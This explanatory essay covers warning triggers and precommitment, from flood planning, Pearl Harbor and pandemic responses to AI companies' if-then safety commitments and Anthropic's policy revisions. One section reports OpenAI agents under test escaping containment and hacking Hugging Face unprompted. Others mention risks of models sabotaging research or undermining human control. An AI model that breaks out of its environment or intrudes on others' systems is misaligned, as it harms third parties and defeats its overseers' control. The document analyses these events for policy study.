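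The plan also keeps later choices open, for example by reserving land for a possible new barrier. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this approach into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners map the possible measures, the conditions under which each would stop working, and the other measures still available at that point. The map can show that a cheap measure today would block a better one later.

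Sea level at one place also varies by a few centimetres from year to year because of the weather, so an increase in the rate of rise from 5 to 10 mm a year may take many years to confirm. A planner who waits for statistical proof uses up part of the 30 years. London's planners can tolerate some of this delay because they chose measures for a wide range of futures and left time between reviews. Planners with less slack would need to act on projections before measurements confirmed them.

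### Money released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies work with much shorter deadlines. They have traditionally raised money after a disaster, too late to prevent the avoidable losses. Under forecast-based financing, which the Red Cross helped pioneer, an agency agrees beforehand which forecast will trigger a payment, how large the payment will be, and how it will be used.

In 2020, the United Nations used two triggers for flood aid along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. A forecast about ten days ahead started preparations, and a more accurate one about five days ahead released the aid. Both triggers were met that July, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, many of them before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day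 without eating during the flood, and they reported eating better three months later.

The result supports early payment once a bad flood is on its way. It can't show how low the trigger should be, because that also depends on how often the agency would pay out before floods that never came. Cash is still useful after a false alarm, since a family can spend it on food or school fees. If 15 of the agency's 20 were useful anyway, the real cost of a false alarm would be 5, and the probability needed to justify payment would fall from 2% to 0.5%. An evacuation has little value if the storm turns away, so it should require a higher probability than a cash payment against the same loss.

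### Should the response be automatic?

An automatic trigger saves the time people would otherwise spend debating, which can matter a lot when the quantity is growing fast. If it doubles every two months, allowing four months for debate means lowering the trigger by another factor of four. Agreeing on an automatic trigger also forces people to settle disputes about cost and responsibility before anyone knows who will have to pay.

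But a fixed rule can contain a mistake. For the 2015–16 growing season, Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out according to a model of rainfall and crops. A severe drought left more than six million people short of food, yet the model initially calculated that no payment was due. The model was based on a slower-growing variety of maize than many farmers had planted. The agency corrected this and agreed to pay about $8 million, but because nobody had planned for overriding the formula, the process took months and the money arrived only around the start of 2017.

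Relying on expert judgement is safer when the experts know how long they can deliberate before they must act, as the space agencies did with asteroid 2024 YR4. A rule that automatically launched a mission when the probability of impact reached their 1% threshold would have wasted a great deal of money.

The likely losses from a false alarm and from a missed event are a better guide to setting a trigger than a general preference for rules or experts. In Bangladesh, agencies made only cheap preparations on the early, less reliable forecast and waited for a better one before spending most of the money. Where even the main response is cheap compared with the potential loss and the deadline is short, it makes sense to start the response automatically and let it go ahead unless named people stop it within a set time. For an expensive response that nobody can reverse, an automatic trigger should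 start the preparations and fix the date of the final decision, so that arguing about when to meet does not delay it.

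## Do people act when the warning comes?

A well-placed trigger protects people only if someone acts on it. The cost-loss rule assumes that whoever pays for prevention also bears the loss, but these are often different people. Suppose ten governments would share the earlier loss of 1,000 equally, and any one of them could prevent it by paying 20. Each would save itself only 100, so none would act alone until the probability passed 20%, whereas a single agency bearing the whole loss would act once it passed 2%.

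Officials may read the evidence correctly and still delay, partly to protect their reputations. Suppose an official expects four times as much blame for ignoring a real danger as for raising a false alarm. If avoiding blame were all that mattered, this official would also wait until the probability reached 20%. Officials may also delay because prevention costs money now, while the loss may fall in a successor's term. Someone who gives that later loss half its weight will wait for 4% instead of 2%.

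### Missing warnings and unused warnings

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the RAND Corporation historian Roberta Wohlstetter, distinguishes signals, the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, from noise, everything else that reached the same officials. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where warships lay within Pearl Harbor, but it also asked about ships in other ports. On 27 November, the Navy sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. The Army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb. About 50 minutes before the attack, radar operators saw a large group of aircraft, but the officer they told assumed these were American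 bombers due from California.

Wohlstetter concluded that before Pearl Harbor the United States had plenty of relevant evidence but could not distinguish it from irrelevant information. Historians who work backwards from the attack can easily find the messages that fit, much as researchers who study only collapsed populations find rising variance. Collecting more messages would have added noise as well as signals.

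The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that most major failures happen because authorities dismiss correct estimates, which he says they often do. Pearl Harbor was different, because nobody had put the evidence together into a clear warning of an attack on Hawaii. One of Betts's examples is Israel in 1973, where the command thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. Nothing happened in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, who had taken the danger seriously, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. In October Elazar was right but could not persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked on the 6th.

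Betts's main claim is that no reorganisation can prevent such failures, because a cure for one error tends to cause another. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. Before the 1973 war, people made the opposite mistake by trusting analysts' finished assessments that war was unlikely and disregarding new evidence against them. A rule that corrected either mistake would have made the other worse. Routine worst-case analysis would produce constant false alarms. Even a successful warning can damage the forecaster's reputation, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, making the warning look false.

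Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in which accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The best reply I know of is Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which examines successes as well as failures. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had aircraft carriers waiting. Dahl concludes that warnings succeed when they are specific and the leaders who receive them are willing to listen, and both conditions can be improved.

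Dahl's evidence shows that the frequency of failures can change. Betts did not deny this, and it is compatible with his claim that some failures will always occur. But for a catastrophe that society can't survive once, a lower failure rate may not be enough, and measures that work without any warning become more valuable. Spreading out the aircraft in Hawaii would have been one such measure.

### An epidemic that never came and one that did

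In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories identified a swine virus that seemed to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and later tests suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American and asked Congress for $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October, although no outbreak had appeared anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. The government stopped the program on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people, because some had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and the plan's main advocate, lost his job the next year.

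If a severe pandemic would have cost $10 billion and the vaccine would have prevented half of that, spending $135 million made sense as long as the chance of one was above 2.7%. The more serious criticism is that officials committed themselves to too much at once. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review of the programme by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg at the request of the US health secretary, found that experts had been overconfident on thin evidence and that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. The government could have ordered the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. It had also failed to work out what evidence would make it reconsider.

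Sencer answered that influenza might spread faster than anyone could distribute a stockpile. The pace of vaccination in autumn 1976 gives this some support. At that rate, vaccinating the whole population would have taken about a year, though people would presumably have been more eager to get vaccinated during a real pandemic. A stockpile saves only the months needed to make the vaccine, so the plan to wait also required a faster way of giving it.

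In 2020 many governments made the opposite mistake. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alarm at the time. At that point there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. By 11 March, when WHO's director-general first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

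The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, reported in May 2021. It thought WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, but that governments lost far more time afterwards. The panel said too many of them chose to "wait and see", and it called February 2020 a lost month. The UK's public inquiry reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. Britain locked down on 23 March 2020, and the inquiry cited modelling which suggested that doing so a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That number depends on the model, but if infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. The inquiry also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

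This warning went mostly unused. WHO's declaration didn't oblige governments to do much, and WHO had been accused of exaggerating after the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than feared. Some governments did act. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and South Korean officials asked companies to develop tests in late January. Taiwan had been through a frightening outbreak of another coronavirus in 2003, and South Korea had been through one in 2015, which probably made their leaders more willing to listen.

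A plan in stages would have improved both decisions. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine and held back the injections. In February 2020 governments could have bought tests and protective equipment and trained contact tracers long before they knew whether they would need to close schools.

### Pandemic bonds

A payment triggered by a formula should avoid this hesitation, since nobody has to authorise it. In 2017 the World Bank arranged $425 million of pandemic insurance for poor countries, most of it through bonds. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, these included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, a minimum number of deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, and evidence that cases were still growing.

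The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, which killed more than 2,200 people, because too few of the deaths were in any second country. For COVID-19, they paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or about $3 million each, in mid-April 2020, two and a half months after WHO's declaration.

Strict payout conditions made the insurance cheaper, because investors charge more when they are more likely to lose their money. That is reasonable for insurance that compensates people after a disaster, but the World Bank had presented this money as a way to stop outbreaks early. The formula prevented hesitation once payment was due, but the negotiators had written a long delay into it. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

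### Will anything serve as a fire alarm for AI?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people would still be waiting for permission to worry about advanced AI when it was too late. He starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let white smoke into the room through a vent. Of students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make people cough.

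If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups. Eight groups are a small sample, but someone reported the smoke in only three of them, which is far too few to be due to chance if the true rate is 98%.

Yudkowsky argues that people fail to act because they don't want to look frightened. They stay calm while checking how others react, so everyone sees only calm faces. On his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when it sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too, so leaving won't look foolish.

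Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no fire alarm, because the smoke is "always going to be arguable". After each impressive result, sceptics can say that the task was easier than it looked, and they will often be right, since the first tasks AI masters are those whose difficulty people most overestimated. The people closest to a breakthrough can also misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Leading AI researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky expected neither to happen until AGI was almost here.

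One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls, so someone who keeps giving the same distant estimate may be reasoning correctly. But each roll also has a 5% chance of showing a 1, which in the running example is more than enough to justify prevention. Yudkowsky argues that people who say it is too early to prepare should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and when, and that if they can't, they are probably procrastinating.

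Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubted that they need a single alarm to overcome it. She argued that real fire alarms don't work that way. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even while an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, giving them an excuse to leave, or having the backing of someone in authority. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew through scattered evidence, argument and a few people willing to look silly, without any single decisive event. Alarms also exist only because people build them, and AI has none partly because nobody has agreed on one.

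Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people in the smoke experiment took others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. If they are right, clearer evidence would be more useful than Yudkowsky suggests, which supports Grace on this point. A study of video recordings of public fights, quoted by the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually step in, and that somebody is more likely to help in busier places. A fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than a wisp of smoke is. The dispute about AI is therefore largely about whether the evidence will become clear while there is still time to act. Grace admitted that the usual gradual process did not look obviously adequate.

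### The response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one at OpenAI had told them to. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) called the break-in the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about.

The first responses came within days. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill had sponsors from both parties. It would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and allow the Department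 of Homeland Security to order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

Many companies drew a different lesson. Perrigo reports that dozens, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban models with downloadable weights. Safety advocates feared those models most, because they were only months behind OpenAI's and users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

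Congress returned to the matter in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, led a Senate investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), and other senators questioned OpenAI separately (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI, which called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the incident was serious. At a Senate hearing the next day, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

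The heads of two leading AI companies also responded publicly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing development because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Altman also called for a slowdown, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

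This evidence favors Grace over Yudkowsky on embarrassment. A senator and the head of an AI company can now talk publicly about catastrophe without looking foolish. Yudkowsky has done better so far on whether an event can settle the argument. Amodei wrote that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and people could blame a single company. Those who took it seriously still disagreed about what to do. Grace had predicted something like this too, since people who agree there is a fire may disagree about whether to look around or jump out of the window.

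The incident isn't a full test of either view. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was unrelated to Hugging Face, so some of the change in mood would probably have happened anyway. Ten weeks after the news broke, Washington had responded largely with a proposed law, investigations and a hearing, none of which by itself required any company to change what it did. Nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to an incident like this. MIT Technology Review reported, as relayed by Newsroom America, that even regulators who wanted to act had to rely on lawsuits and consumer-protection laws because state AI laws had gaps.

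### Promises made in advance

Committing in advance could get people to act on a warning when they otherwise wouldn't. Grace notes that nobody looks frightened when following a rule written long before, and that the people who write such rules are under less pressure than those who have to act. But when the time comes to keep the commitment, whoever made it may have good reasons to break it.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. People who expect it to relent will build anyway, because they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them really will be the better choice.

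Suppose a company promises to stop a project if a certain warning appears. When it does, stopping would cost the company 100 but spare it 30 in harm. The company will keep its promise only if breaking it would bring a penalty of at least 70, for instance in fines or lost customers. If outsiders would discover only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least 140. Evaluators inside the company can make discovery more likely, so that a smaller penalty is enough, but if there is no penalty, they can only report the breach.

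Penalties that people impose on themselves work to some extent. In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, but only 11% accepted it. Companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to be more willing than smokers to accept a penalty that might do them serious harm.

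The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to illustrate how people can bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company that can rewrite its own policy is not bound in this way, because it can revise a promise instead of breaking it. The proposed shutdown law would take the decision away from the company, although governments can change their minds too.

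Delaying the effect of any change is a better safeguard than forbidding all revision, since a promise may rest on a bad measurement, as Malawi's drought insurance did. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their own pay, but the change takes effect only after the next House election. A company could agree that any weakening of its safety rules will take effect a year later. If it can usually see a trigger coming only six months ahead, a revision made at that point would take effect too late to avoid the trigger. Someone outside the company would still have to enforce the delay, or the company could revise that too.

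A promise can help even if there is no penalty for breaking it. It gives employees and outsiders a definite point at which to ask why the company hasn't acted, and the company has to explain publicly if it backs away from the promise, as Anthropic did when it revised its own commitments. This helps most when embarrassment or confusion stops people from acting. If they hold back because acting would hurt the company, as often happens when rivals are close behind, the promise is likely to fail unless someone else can enforce it.

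## How have if-then commitments for AI worked in practice?

In 2023, AI companies began to promise what they would do if their models became dangerous. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified ability, and to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. That ability is called the *capability threshold*, or tripwire.

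Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments, explained them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The aim is to avoid the burden of difficult safeguards until a model is close to needing them. This also makes it easier for people to agree on a commitment when they disagree about timing, because those who expect dangerous AI soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to do little more than testing for now.

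### A threshold for weapons advice

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. A capable enough model would give that expertise to anyone who asked.

Karnofsky defines the threshold for a hypothetical user, a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

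Nobody can test this directly, because the participants would have to make and release real weapons. Developers need substitutes, and the more realistic ones cost more. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real ones but use a harmless organism. Novices can work with a human expert who answers by text message, which shows where they get stuck and gives testers realistic questions to put to a model. The cheapest substitute is a biology and chemistry exam, and most tests in 2024 were exams like this.

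Passing an exam is much easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails is probably far from the threshold. Models should also start passing before they become dangerous, which gives a developer that responds at that point a buffer. Testers still have to work hard to get a model's best performance, because a better prompt or an extra tool may reveal an ability that ordinary testing missed.

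In Karnofsky's example, once a model is at the threshold, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting weapons advice. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer dangerous questions. If the developer can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the threshold is near.

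Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for mass persuasion, and one for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. To qualify, an ability should carry a real chance of more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and the safeguards should be hard to build. If safeguards are quick and cheap to build, a developer should adopt them as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, which agrees with the cost-loss rule.

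Karnofsky also wanted each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For a weapons threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show that, so the developer should act as if the danger were real.

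### Company policies and the laws that followed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic defined Level 3 in detail but left Level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

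OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Under its first framework, OpenAI would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. Its April 2025 revision kept two thresholds, high and critical, and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind at first named critical capability levels without committing to particular safeguards for each. By the third version of its framework, in September 2025, it had added recommended security levels and extended the framework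 to cover manipulation and models that might undermine human control.

Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause much like OpenAI's. He thought voluntary commitments would help work out which tests and safeguards were practical, but he did not expect them to stop companies from racing for large profits. He hoped regulators could start turning proven commitments into law about two years later.

The laws arrived roughly on time, but their requirements differ slightly from if-then commitments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies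 that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable.

None of these laws specifies an AI ability at which every company must stop. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for ignoring its own framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin. By the previous section's reasoning, a fine of that size would rarely be enough to make an expensive promise worth keeping.

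### What happened near the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could. The safeguards included separate AI systems, called classifiers, that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the cost to the company had been reasonable.

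In this case the commitment did roughly what Karnofsky intended, since the company acted before it had proof. But about a week before Anthropic had to meet the standard, it made the standard easier to meet. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded sophisticated insiders from the people Level 3 security had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

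Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in computing power between models its tests would flag and models that would be dangerous. After a year, the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer's size with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew.

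By February 2026 the main difficulty was interpreting test results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The results are ambiguous because the tests are easy. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and that every model that has crossed it passes the test. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 69% if only 5% of harmless models pass, but to only 11% if 90% of them do. A fail would still mean that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, but hardly any models fail.

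Anthropic supported one of the realistic laboratory trials that were meant to settle the question, but reported that the evidence remained ambiguous. One reason it gave was that such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

A trial published that month shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic material. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On one task, growing cells, 69% of those with AI succeeded and 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and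 colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about a threshold like Karnofsky's. Because so few people finished, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%, so even if the tasks had been a perfect substitute for making a weapon, the trial could not have established whether that rate was above or below 10%. Anthropic had also released newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, by the time the results came out.

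A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer to organise. Starting a trial with each new model and reusing the same laboratory and control group would save time, but the results would still be for the previous model when the next one was ready.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore begun writing reports on the risk that its most capable models might sabotage its work, even if they had not crossed the threshold.

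Ambiguous evidence matters less when safeguards are cheap. In the running example, an agency that knows only that the risk is between 10% and 60% should still buy prevention at a cost of 20. At a cost of 400, prevention is worth buying only if the risk is above 40%, so the agency can't tell whether to buy it. Anthropic could afford classifiers while it was unsure. A long halt would cost far more, and a company that is unsure itself will struggle to persuade its rivals or a government to bear that cost too.

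### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The table compares the old and new policies, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its account of earlier versions.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, with a possible exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
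| Safeguards for more capable future models | Lists of required controls, mostly still to be written | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing Level 3 safeguards | Required | Kept or improved |
| Plans for better safeguards | Driven by the next level's requirements | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Tests and reports on whether models need stricter safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

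Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

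Anthropic gave three main reasons. Ambiguous test results had made the public case for action weak. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress. A single company also could not provide some of the safeguards the old policy would have required. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies. No amount of warning time would have been enough, because there was no known way to provide that protection.

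Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models.

Time's headline was that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge", and critics accused the company of breaking a promise. They can quote Anthropic's own description of its commitment, from October 2024, as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed a draft. He told Time that without clear thresholds there might be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets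 off an alarm.

Defenders can point out that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and that the October 2024 version already said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by the time of the rewrite, supported it. Anthropic also noted that it could have kept the old promise on paper by setting easy requirements for the levels it had left blank, which would have been less honest than admitting the problem.

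The escape clause is a weaker defence than it looks, because it depended on what a competitor had done or was about to do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company's pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome, so nobody found out whether it would have kept it. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, and anyone relying on a similar promise from another company should expect the same.

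The new policy depends heavily on outsiders reading Anthropic's reports. In an early test in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report's section on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had too few respondents and badly framed questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

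The review gave the public a better picture of the risk, but it did not oblige Anthropic to act, because under the policy the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. In April Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes reviews harder for Anthropic to avoid, but it still does not have to act on their findings.

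Anthropic made four smaller updates between April and July 2026. In the first, it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the latest on its policy page on 2 December.

### The acceleration threshold

Version 3.4 also contains the threshold that Anthropic reached in November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways for the company to meet its threshold for automated AI research. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI to improve at twice the earlier pace, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

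Doubling the pace is a hard condition to meet. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, software has to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years.

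The people doing the research must speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of progress would take nine times as much research labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times after some months, because the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that the overall pace doubles only after AI has transformed the work inside the company.

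Confirming the change also takes time. If a company needs a year of results to be sure that its pace has doubled, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. That is why expected acceleration counts as well as observed acceleration.

Anthropic's August reports show how much can depend on a sharp threshold when the measurement is imprecise. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought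 it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026, after a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main measure was an index combining many benchmarks, including scores from models Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare the year from October 2025 with the earlier trend.

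| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

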